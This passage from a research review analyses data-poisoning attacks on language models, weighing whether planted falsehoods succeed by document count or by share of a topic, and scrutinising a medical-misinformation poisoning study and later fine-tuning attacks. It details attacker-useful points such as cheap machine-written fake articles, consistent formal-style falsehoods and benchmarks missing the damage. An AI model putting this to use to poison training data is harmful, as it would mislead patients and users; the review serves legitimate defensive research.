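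Their theory comes closer to the problem of competing evidence. In a simplified regression problem, each training example gives information about one of many unknown quantities. If each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can outweigh them, and raising the poison rate mainly increases the number of quantities with a large error. If clean examples are plentiful, the poison shifts every estimate slightly, in proportion to the poison rate. That resembles the difference between obscure and well-covered topics, but the derivation is for regression and does not directly predict what a language model will write.

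### An experiment that could separate them

The earlier clean test held the planted text fixed. A fuller version would independently vary the amounts of planted text, true text on the topic and unrelated text, at more than one model size. Invented facts would make this practical because the researchers would control everything the corpus contained about those facts. They could write two versions of each fact and choose at random which to treat as true, so that neither the true nor the false versions were more plausible on average.

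Wei and colleagues provide a good template: they randomly assigned numbers of copies to many texts within a single training run. To check that the kinds of inserted text did not interfere with one another, they also trained separate models on one kind at a time and got matching results. A researcher studying beliefs could likewise give each fact its own combination of planted and true statements, such as 0, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 of each. One run would cover all 25 combinations, and four runs would cover two corpus sizes at each of two model sizes. Further runs with different seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

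The three accounts predict different results at a given model size:

| Change | Count | Corpus share | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More true text on the topic, in place of unrelated text | No change | No change | Weaker effect |
| More unrelated text | No change | Weaker effect | No change |
| Four times the planted and true text, same corpus size | Stronger effect | Stronger effect | No change |
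| Four times as much of everything | Stronger effect | No change | No change |

The truth may lie somewhere between these accounts, so the analysis should estimate how much each amount matters. One way is to fit the log-likelihood margin between the planted and true answers:

margin = a + b_f log n_f − b_t log n_t − c log D

The competition formula corresponds to b_f = b_t = 1 and c = 0, with a equal to log(w_f / w_t). If only the count matters, b_t and c are both zero. If only the corpus share matters, b_t is zero and c equals b_f. If b_t is between zero and b_f, true text protects a belief, but an attacker can offset any increase in true text with a proportionally smaller increase in planted text. Facts with no statements on one side need separate treatment, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Facts with no true statements would show how many planted statements a model needs before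 it learns the claim at all.

Both kinds of statement should vary equally in wording and be spread evenly through training, since the timing results from Wei and colleagues suggest that text seen late in training would otherwise have an advantage. The test questions should use new wording, and the researchers should ask them again after post-training.

One drawback of invented facts is that an invented company lacks the background information that exists for a real subject. A falsehood about the size of Texas, for example, has to compete with maps, road distances and everything else that implies the state's true size. Repeating the experiment with real but obscure subjects, whose existing text researchers could find and count, would help to show how much that background matters.

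## What models learn from text that contradicts itself

Several studies have run parts of such an experiment, putting conflicting answers to the same question into one training set and measuring how the model divides its probability between them. If one answer regularly gets more probability than its frequency would explain, its text carries more weight in the competition formula, and it is then useful to ask which features of the text are responsible.

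Few studies examine what models learn from contradictory training text. Most research on conflicting information concerns prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) names only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within training data. One found that models were less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones.

### Random errors and false rules

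For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. In one corpus the errors were random, so the mistake could not be predicted from the problem. In another, a single false rule produced the error in every problem of a given type. To give an invented example, the rule might be to drop the minus sign whenever a term moves across an equation.

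The score is the correct solution's share of the total probability the model assigns to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would therefore score exactly 0.500. The table gives averages over four seeds.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
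| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Small models spread probability over answers they have never encountered, so the low scores at the top of the random-error column don't show that these models prefer mistakes. On a similar test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any false solutions gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, against 99.7% for an 86-million-parameter one. Contested questions may be especially hard for small models to learn. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) compares a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one from the same family, and finds that the smaller model's predictions are worse where more continuations are plausible, even when the contexts are equally common. A model can therefore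 depart from the training frequencies because it learned them poorly, not because it prefers certain answers.

For the largest model in the table, the correct solutions had 59% of the probability and the random errors 41%. In the competition formula, a correct solution weighed about 1.4 times as much as one with a random error. Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed the false rule. The scores slightly below 50% in that column are mostly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since shorter strings tend to be more probable.

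Krestnikov found the same lack of resistance in ordinary prose. A fixed mapping replaced every name in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The trained models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs, although the two versions usually differed in length.

Changing the proportion of errors had different effects for random errors and for a single false rule. With one, two and four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution's share was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, whereas copying frequencies would give 50%, 33.3% and 20%. Each correct solution therefore counted for about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3 times as much as each error. Among solutions of equal length, these ratios were smaller, at about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8, and Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage does not shrink as errors become more common. With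 a single false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were.

Honest mistakes on the web are probably more like the random errors. People misremember a date in many different ways, and a model trained on all of them can still favour the correct one. Someone planting false text would put the same wrong date on every page, which removes this advantage. The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own answers. Models of 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Part of that gap arises because random errors divide probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first even if its own probability hasn't risen.

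The correct solution did come out ahead of one false rule, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. That rule changed the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result. A planted page with one false figure in an otherwise accurate account seems similar, so a consistent falsehood may not always get equal weight.

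### When a model can predict the error

Random errors might be at a disadvantage for two reasons. They take many forms, and the problem gives no clue to which form will appear. Krestnikov separated these two properties in a further experiment on arithmetic. Each problem had a list of about 17 possible wrong answers, and the scoring always used the full list. The corpora differed only in the rule for choosing which wrong answer to print.

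In the random corpus, the wrong answers were chosen at random. In the "learnable" corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the true product. In an invented example, every problem whose first number ends in 3 might have an answer that is 12 too high. A model can learn such a pattern and apply it to problems that weren't in its training data, so the test used new problems.

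| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer, models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula too complex for the models to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By two or three digits of the problem | 47.6–49.2% (two smallest models only) |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |

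The correct answer was therefore about 5 points above the benchmark when the model could not predict the error and about 7 points below it when the model could. This means true text had roughly 1.2 times the weight of false text in the first case and under 0.8 times in the second. The formula the models could not learn was just as systematic as the one they could, but it gave the same result as chance, so a pattern helped the false side only if the model learned it.

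Models with a share below 50% had not necessarily adopted the planted answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the combined probability of itself and the specific wrong answer that matched the false pattern. Much of the remaining probability was on other wrong answers. Learning the false pattern may have made the models more likely to give the planted answer, or just less sure of their arithmetic, and the saved results cannot distinguish the two. The problems in the two corpora also differed.

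The study's title comes from an idea that Krestnikov has since withdrawn as a finding. The idea was that training compresses text, so a model should favor the correct answer more strongly when the falsehood takes more information to describe. At 86 million parameters, however, the correct answer's share did not rise when the false rule required a longer table of stored numbers. It was 55.6% with 1 number, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

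It is uncertain how much of this applies to a claim about California. The planted answer never varies, so it is perfectly predictable, which should help the attacker. But road distances and maps contradict the planted claim about California, whereas nothing else in the mathematics corpora contradicted the false rule. The even split between truth and falsehood is therefore a better guide to self-contained subjects, such as the history of an obscure company, than to facts that many other facts depend on.

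### Style and agreement with the majority

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested conflicting texts that differed in style, whereas the mathematics corpora used the same style for true and false text. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, including a birth date, a university and an employer. Each set appeared in biographies of a different style, with five wordings of each. After fine-tuning Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on all the biographies, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the two versions. Each detail had only one competing version, so a pairwise test is fair here.

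The newspaper version won 63.9% of comparisons with the version written like a novel and 60.7% with the version written like social media posts. Correct spelling beat poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons. Newspapers and scientific reports did equally well. When the test statements were also written like a novel, the newspaper version still beat the novel version in 64.8% of comparisons, so the preference did not depend on a match between test and training style. The preference ranged from 80% for birth dates to 55% for employers, depending on the detail, and grew with model size in the Pythia family.

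Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of their training text. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, they added unattributed biographies and varied how often these supported each group's version. They then tested the model on other people, who had no such extra biographies. The model favoured neither group when the support was equal, but when most of it went to one group, the model also favoured that group's claims about these other people. This happened even when the only difference between the groups was whether the issue number of a single newspaper was above or below 1,000.

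The preference for newspaper style disappeared in the same way when newspapers and novels had equal support in the fine-tuning data, and it reversed when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels.

True text can therefore protect a belief indirectly, by teaching the model which kinds of page usually agree with others. An attacker could exploit the same process by publishing plenty of accurate material under one name before adding the falsehood. Formal style also gives true text only a temporary advantage, since anyone can have a chatbot write planted pages in newspaper style. That advantage would hold mainly against planted text that has to look casual, such as the website comments that Graf and colleagues considered.

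These effect sizes are hard to carry over to pretraining. A small advantage on every question could win every comparison, so winning 60% of comparisons does not mean having 1.5 times the weight. The learned trust in sources also took about ten passes over a small dataset to reach full strength, while pretraining typically covers most web pages only a few times.

### Sources and kinds of author

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader account of how models handle contradictory text in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. On this view, a model learns that its training text comes from different kinds of author, and that authors who are right about one thing tend to share features, such as a formal style, with those who are right about others. The researchers call such a cluster of authors a persona. When given a question, the model infers a persona from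 the wording and continues the text accordingly.

Their main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned a model called Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others with no factual connection to them. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on false answers cut the automatic score to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions did not make the model more truthful, which suggests that practice at answering was not the cause. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

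A small experiment with invented arithmetic shows when such a persona can form. Every equation began with a label for its supposed author, and every operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. The researchers introduced new authors who used three operators, then tested which meaning the model would give a fourth operator in their equations. If the corpus contained a group of authors who were truthful about every operator, the model chose the true meaning for a new author who had been truthful about the first three. If each author was truthful about different operators, there was no clear pattern, and the model tended to choose the false meaning even for the most truthful new author.

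A simple classifier that read the arithmetic models' internal activations could recover both the true answer and the false one, whichever author the equation named. So a model might store both a planted claim and the true one, and give the planted answer only when a question is worded the way people who repeat the claim write. If so, fine-tuning for truthfulness could suppress many planted claims at once, but probably not those the model learned from text resembling its reliable sources. However, the equations had explicit author labels, which real web text often lacks.

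*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a source's record affects what a model later learns from it. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these people, along with statements about who each alias stood for. Statements that began with one random string always matched the answers, and those that began with another never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any answers to check them against.

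The model relied more on new statements that carried the reliable string. The effect was small but consistent across 20 seeds. Among models of different sizes, it became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and it was stronger when the string was a better guide to reliability. The model predicted both kinds of statement equally well during training, so it had learned the unreliable ones too but used them less when answering. Checking whether a model can complete a planted page would therefore overstate how much the page affects its answers.

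One result doesn't fit, and the researchers could not explain it. When they asked the model directly who an alias was, statements with a string it had never encountered did better than statements with the reliable string.

Evidence on real sources is mixed, and most of it concerns text in the prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have learned credibility ratings for eight news outlets. These ratings broadly match those of a professional rating service but include some clear errors. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between a source's reliability and how far models changed their answers was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for popularity. Bigger and newer models did no better. The models followed their own estimates of reliability fairly closely, but those estimates were poor.

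Explicit labels of a source's reliability work on some models but not others. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described its source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when the stated reliability was 90%, while the figure hardly affected OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), an untrustworthy source influenced every model's summaries, even when the model was told to ignore it. If models judge sources this badly when the sources are named, it would be unwise to count on source reputation as a strong protection during training.

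### Repetition, forgetting and thresholds

All the weights so far assume that the model learns both claims, but whether it learns a rare claim depends on how often the claim appears. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects ten times, 100 training steps apart. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the facts in those passages. The probability rose sharply after each exposure, then fell until the next one, quickly at first and more slowly later.

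Exact copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and 2,000 steps after the start both had produced about the same gain. A 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. The amount of earlier training made no clear difference. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned about as much per exposure as one trained on 170 billion.

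If the next mention of a fact comes too late, the model will have lost everything it gained from the last one. Chang and colleagues infer that when the gap between mentions exceeds some limit, the model never learns the fact, however long training continues. They estimated this limit by extending fitted forgetting curves and did not observe it directly. The limit depends on the training settings, and was dozens of times shorter when each training step used a sixteenth as much text.

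The number of tokens between planted documents also measures their share of the corpus, because doubling the unrelated text doubles the distance between them. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 planted documents were on average about 48 million tokens apart in the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and about 1 billion apart for the 13-billion-parameter one, and both attacks worked. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, far outside the range of those experiments.

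The sharp threshold that Gu and colleagues found in the mixing ratio has the same practical effect, though they attribute it to limited capacity instead of forgetting. They also measured how it changes with model size. They mixed 10,000 invented biographies into web text, made some far more frequent than others, and looked for the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold frequency was proportional to

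1 / M^1.15

where M is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger could thus learn facts about 14 times rarer. Families of released models, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2, showed a similar trend when the researchers used the page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough guide to how often web text mentions a fact.

This relationship offers another explanation of why a near-constant number of documents might be enough. Suppose developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, as Souly and colleagues did in their main runs. The corpus then grows in proportion to M, and the number of mentions at the threshold is

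threshold frequency × corpus size ∝ M / M^1.15 = 1 / M^0.15

With a model and corpus both ten times larger, the number of mentions required falls by about 30%. So if models and corpora grew together, a rule based entirely on corpus share would look almost like a fixed count. For a model of fixed size, a corpus ten times larger would require ten times as many mentions. This calculation is speculative, because Gu and colleagues studied thousands of uncontested facts in small models, and a backdoor or a single falsehood may not follow the same curve. Developers also now train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which by this reasoning makes rare claims harder to plant.

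The threshold depends on how many times a fact is stated, so concise text passes it with fewer tokens. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 10% Wikipedia biographies. They then added bare entries with a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%. Entries amounting to a tenth of the original biographies' tokens quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, and three times as many entries raised it about twentyfold. A planted page that states its claim in one line and then adds 500 words of filler wastes most of its tokens.

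Competition for capacity may also make beliefs unstable during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many intermediate versions of OLMo 3. In one test, the prompt labelled obvious claims as true or false and then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. Scores rose and fell abruptly between neighbouring versions, while standard benchmark results stayed steady. The researchers suggest that general abilities and shallow patterns compete for capacity, and that the latest training data may determine which prevails. A falsehood that sounds plausible could appear well established in one saved version of a model and absent from the next, so it is worth testing more than one.

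### How well topic share holds up

The false-rule experiments give the topic-share hypothesis its best support. When true and false solutions were equally common, the models divided their probability almost evenly between them, and otherwise they favoured the majority. The results with random errors also count against a fixed number of documents. Each problem kept one correct solution, but as the number of errors rose from one to four, the correct solution's share fell from 56% to 36%. However, if every run had the same number of training steps, as the study's standard settings imply, the models also saw each correct solution less often in the larger corpora, which could explain part of the fall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that models are more likely to keep a memorised answer about a subject that is common in the training data when a prompt contradicts it, though this concerns conflicts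 with prompts and not within a corpus.

Consistency, style and source change how much each document counts, but the predicted answer still depends on each side's weighted share of the topic. The measured weights are modest, mostly between 0.8 and 2.3, and matter little when one side greatly outnumbers the other. For example, 250 planted documents competing with 20 true ones of similar length have a topic share of 93%. Giving the true documents 1.4 times the weight lowers the predicted probability of the planted answer only to 90%. An attacker can also avoid most of the reductions in weight by telling one consistent story in formal, correctly spelled prose.

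The findings on forgetting and thresholds contradict a pure topic-share rule. If Chang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues are right, unrelated text can dilute even a planted claim that nobody disputes. Both kinds of rule probably apply. The model's size and how often the planted claim appears in the whole corpus would determine whether the model learns it. The amount of opposing text would then determine how often the model gives the planted claim instead of the opposing one.

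Another difficulty, raised by the persona experiments, is that a model may not have a single probability of giving the planted answer. If the wording of a question determines which stored claim the model repeats, the same share of planted pages in a topic could produce a high error rate for users who write like those pages and a low one for everyone else.

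## Judging the medical misinformation experiment

Most experiments on contradictory text used invented people or mathematics problems. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted falsehoods about real medicine in a corpus that already held much accurate text on the same subjects. Their best-known finding is that a model becomes more likely to write harmful medical statements when misinformation replaces 0.001% of its training tokens. That percentage is a share of the whole corpus, and the misinformation's share of the text on the attacked topic was probably around a thousand times larger.

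### How the attack worked

The researchers used The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. It includes web pages, books, computer code, and biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed, a database of the US National Library of Medicine. The researchers called a source "vulnerable" if almost anyone could add text to it without expert checks, as with web pages, and "stable" if it had some form of moderation or review. Most of the medical mentions in The Pile came from PubMed, but a significant share came from web pages.

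The researchers chose 20 concepts from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million mentions of these 60 concepts, spread across about 4.5% of its documents. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. The researchers attacked some of the concepts and left the others as controls.

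OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the false articles. They read like genuine medical research but contradicted accepted practice, for example by claiming that a standard procedure doesn't work or by playing down its risks. Alber and colleagues generated 5,000 articles for each attacked concept and 50,000 for each field, which implies ten attacked concepts per field. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and generating 50,000 cost less than $100.

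The researchers simulated the poisoning during training instead of editing The Pile. At poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, an average of 5,242 and 10,484 of the about one million tokens in each training step came from false articles. These articles replaced randomly chosen text, so nearly all the accurate medical text remained. The rates were percentages of all training text, not shares of the topic, although TechSpot describes them as percentages of "the relevant information".

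The first set of models consisted of one clean model and six poisoned ones, presumably one for each field at each rate. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The researchers then looked for the smallest dose that would still work, using lower rates and models of 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the poison was only about vaccines. The researchers trained all the poisoned models themselves, although a summary by their own institution, NYU Langone, gives the impression that they poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

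### How the researchers measured harm

The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a concept's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had it write at least 30 more tokens. They also used synonyms for the concept in some prompts. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each was harmful. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage.

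This measure counts any harmful statement, so it does not test whether the model has adopted a particular false claim. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote thousands of separate articles about each concept, and they may not have agreed with one another. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, varied errors had less effect than a single consistent one. Here, variety would not have lowered the score as it does in a pairwise test.

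Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at a dose of 0.001%. This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot puts the harmful share of answers at this dose at just over 7%, so a relative increase of 4.8% would mean a rise from about 6.9% to 7.2%. Detecting so small a difference would take tens of thousands of passages, and the reviewers read hundreds. If the 4.8-point increase and the 7% share describe the same model, the clean model's harmful share was between 2% and 3%.

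A rise of that size can come from very few passages. With 300 passages from each model, for example, an increase from 2.4% to 7.2% would mean about 22 harmful passages instead of 7. Alber and colleagues report that 0.001% was the smallest dose with a statistically significant effect, but their significance test does not account for differences between seeds.

The prompts may also have raised the rates, because four of the ten vaccine prompts mentioned risks, side effects or dangers. Clean and poisoned models received the same prompts, so the difference between them is still evidence of an effect. The difference might be smaller for a neutral question, such as when a child should be vaccinated.

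### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, including MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts).

This is less surprising than it sounds, because an exam covers all of medicine and few of its questions are likely to concern the attacked concepts. The smallest of the five tests had 265 questions, few enough that chance alone can easily move a score by two or three percentage points. Models with 1.3 billion parameters probably also score close to guessing on licensing exams, which leaves little knowledge for the poison to damage.

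Tian and Rizoiu found much the same in a newer model with 9 billion parameters. Further training on a falsehood about the spleen lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 8.0 points. A model given the same training with the true fact scored only 0.2 points higher, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood.

### From 0.001% of the corpus to about 1% of the topic

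The headline dose, 0.001% of a 104.7-billion-token run, is about 1.05 million tokens. The paper reports that this amounted to 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, and cost $5 to generate. That is eight times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in their backdoor attack, and about two and a half times as many tokens.

The topic share takes more guesswork. The estimate below is a separate calculation based on published figures, not one from Alber and colleagues, and it is reliable only to within a factor of about ten.

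About 4.5% of The Pile's documents mention at least one of the 60 concepts. Divided equally, that is 0.075% of documents per concept, or about 79 million tokens in the longer training run. If vaccines are as common as the average concept, then

topic share = 1.05 million / (1.05 million + 79 million) ≈ 1.3%

This calculation assumes that documents mentioning the concepts are of average length, that each mentions only one concept, and that the training run sampled The Pile evenly. It also counts all the text in every document that mentions the topic. A rough check using mentions gives a similar answer. Each of the 60 concepts has about 233,000 mentions on average, and 2,000 planted articles would add 0.9% to that number if each counted as one mention.

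The weakest assumptions are about how much of The Pile mentions vaccines and how much of that text is relevant. If The Pile has ten times as much text about vaccines as about the average concept, the topic share falls to 0.13%. If instead only a tenth of the text that mentions vaccines discusses their safety or effectiveness, the share rises to 12%.

The same method gives estimates for the other doses. The estimates for the 0.5% and 1% rates divide the poison equally among ten attacked concepts. Those for the three lower rates assume that the poison was about a single topic and that the run was 104.7 billion tokens long. The number of articles is the number of planted tokens divided by 600, so the last row shows slightly fewer than 2,000.

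| Corpus share | Planted tokens | Equivalent articles | Estimated topic share | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 315 million | 524,000 | 57% | More than the clean model |
| 0.5% | 157 million | 262,000 | 40% | More than the clean model |
| 0.1% | 105 million | 175,000 | 57% | More than the clean model |
| 0.01% | 10.5 million | 17,000 | 12% | Over 10% |
| 0.001% | 1.05 million | 1,700 | 1.3% | Over 7% |

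The harm figure for 0.01% comes from Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*.

At the higher rates, false text was roughly as common as accurate text on the attacked concepts, so it is not surprising that the models changed. Each field had only 50,000 false articles, so the models also trained on each article about five times at the 0.5% rate and ten times at the 1% rate. The 0.001% result is more worrying because accurate text on the topic probably far outnumbered the false articles. Even so, the false articles made up much more than 0.001% of the text about vaccines, because that figure is a share of all the training data.

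### What the results imply about count and share

Alber and colleagues did not vary the amount of accurate text on a topic while holding the poison fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the topic. The shorter and longer training runs contained different amounts of accurate text, but the models also differed in size and in how their learning rate changed during training.

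The difference matters when the paper applies its result to a larger model. The researchers estimate, in a passage quoted by TechSpot, that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They evidently multiplied the 2,000 articles by 20 because the corpus is about 20 times larger, which assumes that the effect depends on the articles' share of the whole corpus. Under the fixed-count hypothesis, 2,000 articles would still be enough. Under the topic-share hypothesis, the attack would take 40,000 only if Llama 2's corpus covers vaccines as densely as The Pile does. If it covers them half as densely, 20,000 would be enough. An attacker could probably afford any of these numbers, but getting the articles into the corpus would be harder.

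The results at different doses suggest that harm falls more slowly than the amount of poison. When the poison fell from 0.01% to 0.001% of the corpus, the number of poisoned documents also fell tenfold, and their share of the topic fell almost as much, but harmful answers fell only from over 10% to over 7%. Under the competition formula, false text with such a small share should lose most of its effect when its amount falls tenfold. Diminishing returns from repetition could explain the difference. So could chance, because with a few hundred passages per model, each of these rates could easily be off by two or three points.

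The 4.8-point rise at 0.001% also looks larger than a model that simply copies frequencies would produce from a topic share of 1.3%. But a passage can contain several claims, and it counts as harmful if even one of them is. The false articles may also have made up well over 1.3% of the text on the disputed points, because they were written to mislead on medical questions, while much accurate text that mentions vaccines doesn't discuss their safety.

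A better test may already be possible with the data from the first set of models. The researchers generated 5,000 articles for every attacked concept, whether common, like depression, or rare, like a particular drug. If training drew on the articles evenly, each attacked concept in a field received about the same number of poisoned articles, but they made up a larger share of the text about rarer concepts. Harm should then rise by a similar amount for all of them if the number of articles matters, and by more for the rare ones if topic share matters. Alber and colleagues chart how often The Pile mentions each concept in their supplement, but don't compare those counts with harm rates.

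Such a comparison would need a clean baseline for each concept, because a small model is likely to make more mistakes about obscure drugs even without poison. It would also need more reviewed passages, because a few hundred spread over 30 attacked concepts leave only about ten each, which is too few to measure a change of five or even ten percentage points.

### Harm beyond the attacked concepts

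The poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects that no false articles had targeted. Neither hypothesis, in its simplest form, predicts this.

One possible reason is that medical topics overlap. A false article about brain surgery will probably also mention infection, bleeding and painkillers, so a control concept could have received a good deal of poison without being a target. Counting how often the false articles mention the control concepts would show how much.

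The models may also have learned a broader lesson about how reliable medical writing is, as in the earlier experiments on sources and personas. False articles in the style of medical research made up a substantial part of what the models read about medicine. At the 1% rate, under the same rough assumptions as before, they were about 18% of the combined text of the false articles and the material on the 60 concepts. If that broader lesson caused the harm to spread, the share of false text in a whole field may matter as well as its share of a single topic.

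Accurate text on a subject would then protect it less than the topic-share hypothesis suggests. An attacker could damage a model's beliefs about a well-covered subject by flooding related subjects that have less coverage. However, the evidence for spread comes from models given very high doses, and the same may not happen at 0.001%.

### How far the result applies to deployed models

Carew, a physician who reviewed the paper for other clinicians, considers it a significant limitation that the experiment used only one training dataset, The Pile. A different corpus could make the attack easier or harder. The Pile is rich in PubMed text, so an ordinary web corpus might contain fewer accurate medical documents to compete with the false ones. But the experiment put the false articles directly into training, while a real attacker would also have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

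The models were also small and trained on little text compared with today's leading systems. The attack still worked on the 4-billion-parameter model. But larger models learn more from both accurate and false pages, so size alone is no good reason to expect that a larger model would be safe, or that 2,000 articles would work on one trained on trillions of tokens.

A more serious limitation is that none of the models had been through the post-training that deployed assistants receive. Alber and colleagues did fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers, ten times over, but harmful output did not fall significantly. In tests on the model with 0.001% poison, neither adding safety instructions to the prompt nor supplying PubMed abstracts reduced it significantly. These results are weak evidence that assistant training would fail too. With samples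 of a few hundred passages, a moderate reduction could go unnoticed, and the researchers warn that instruction-tuned models might respond differently. In the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues, most of a planted preference disappeared after chat fine-tuning.

The paper also describes a screen that compares a model's output with a database of medical relationships, and which caught 91.9% of harmful content.

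### Later work in medicine

Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment in medicine. Later reviews, such as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite the original result instead.

In the closest extension, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned much larger models, including GPT-4o, on patient notes paired with medical advice (*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*). The poisoned advice discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or called for unnecessary scans. The table shows how often models recommended vaccines and dangerous drug combinations for new patient notes.

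| Model | Advice | Original model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vaccines | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Dangerous drug combinations | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Vaccines | 99.5% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dangerous drug combinations | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Vaccines | 8.0% | 86.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Dangerous drug combinations | 1.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% |

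These effects are far larger than a few percentage points, and they occurred in models that had already been through assistant training. Extensive medical knowledge from pretraining did not prevent the attack. But the attacker controlled the fine-tuning data, and the test questions took the same form as the poisoned examples, so the models may have learned to give bad advice in response to patient notes without changing what they would write about vaccines elsewhere. The Llama 2 vaccine row also shows why a clean control matters. The poisoned model's recommendation rate is only 5.5 points lower than the original model's, but 84 points lower than the cleanly fine-tuned model's.

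Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning barely changed scores on medical benchmarks. That is broadly right, but there were exceptions. GPT-4o scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, after training on poisoned vaccine data and 73.6% after training on clean data. The standard errors were only about 0.7 points, so a chance selection of questions is unlikely to explain the drop. It could still reflect ordinary differences between fine-tuning runs, and someone without the clean version for comparison would probably not have suspected an attack.

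The researchers also varied the percentage of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. Harmful recommendations rose with that percentage, levelling off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays but continuing to rise for vaccines and ultrasound. The clean examples gave appropriate advice on the same kinds of patient notes, so they competed directly with the poisoned ones. If a falsehood needed only a small fixed number of examples, it should have reached its full effect much sooner. The result therefore fits the topic-share hypothesis better, although the number of poisoned examples rose along with the percentage.

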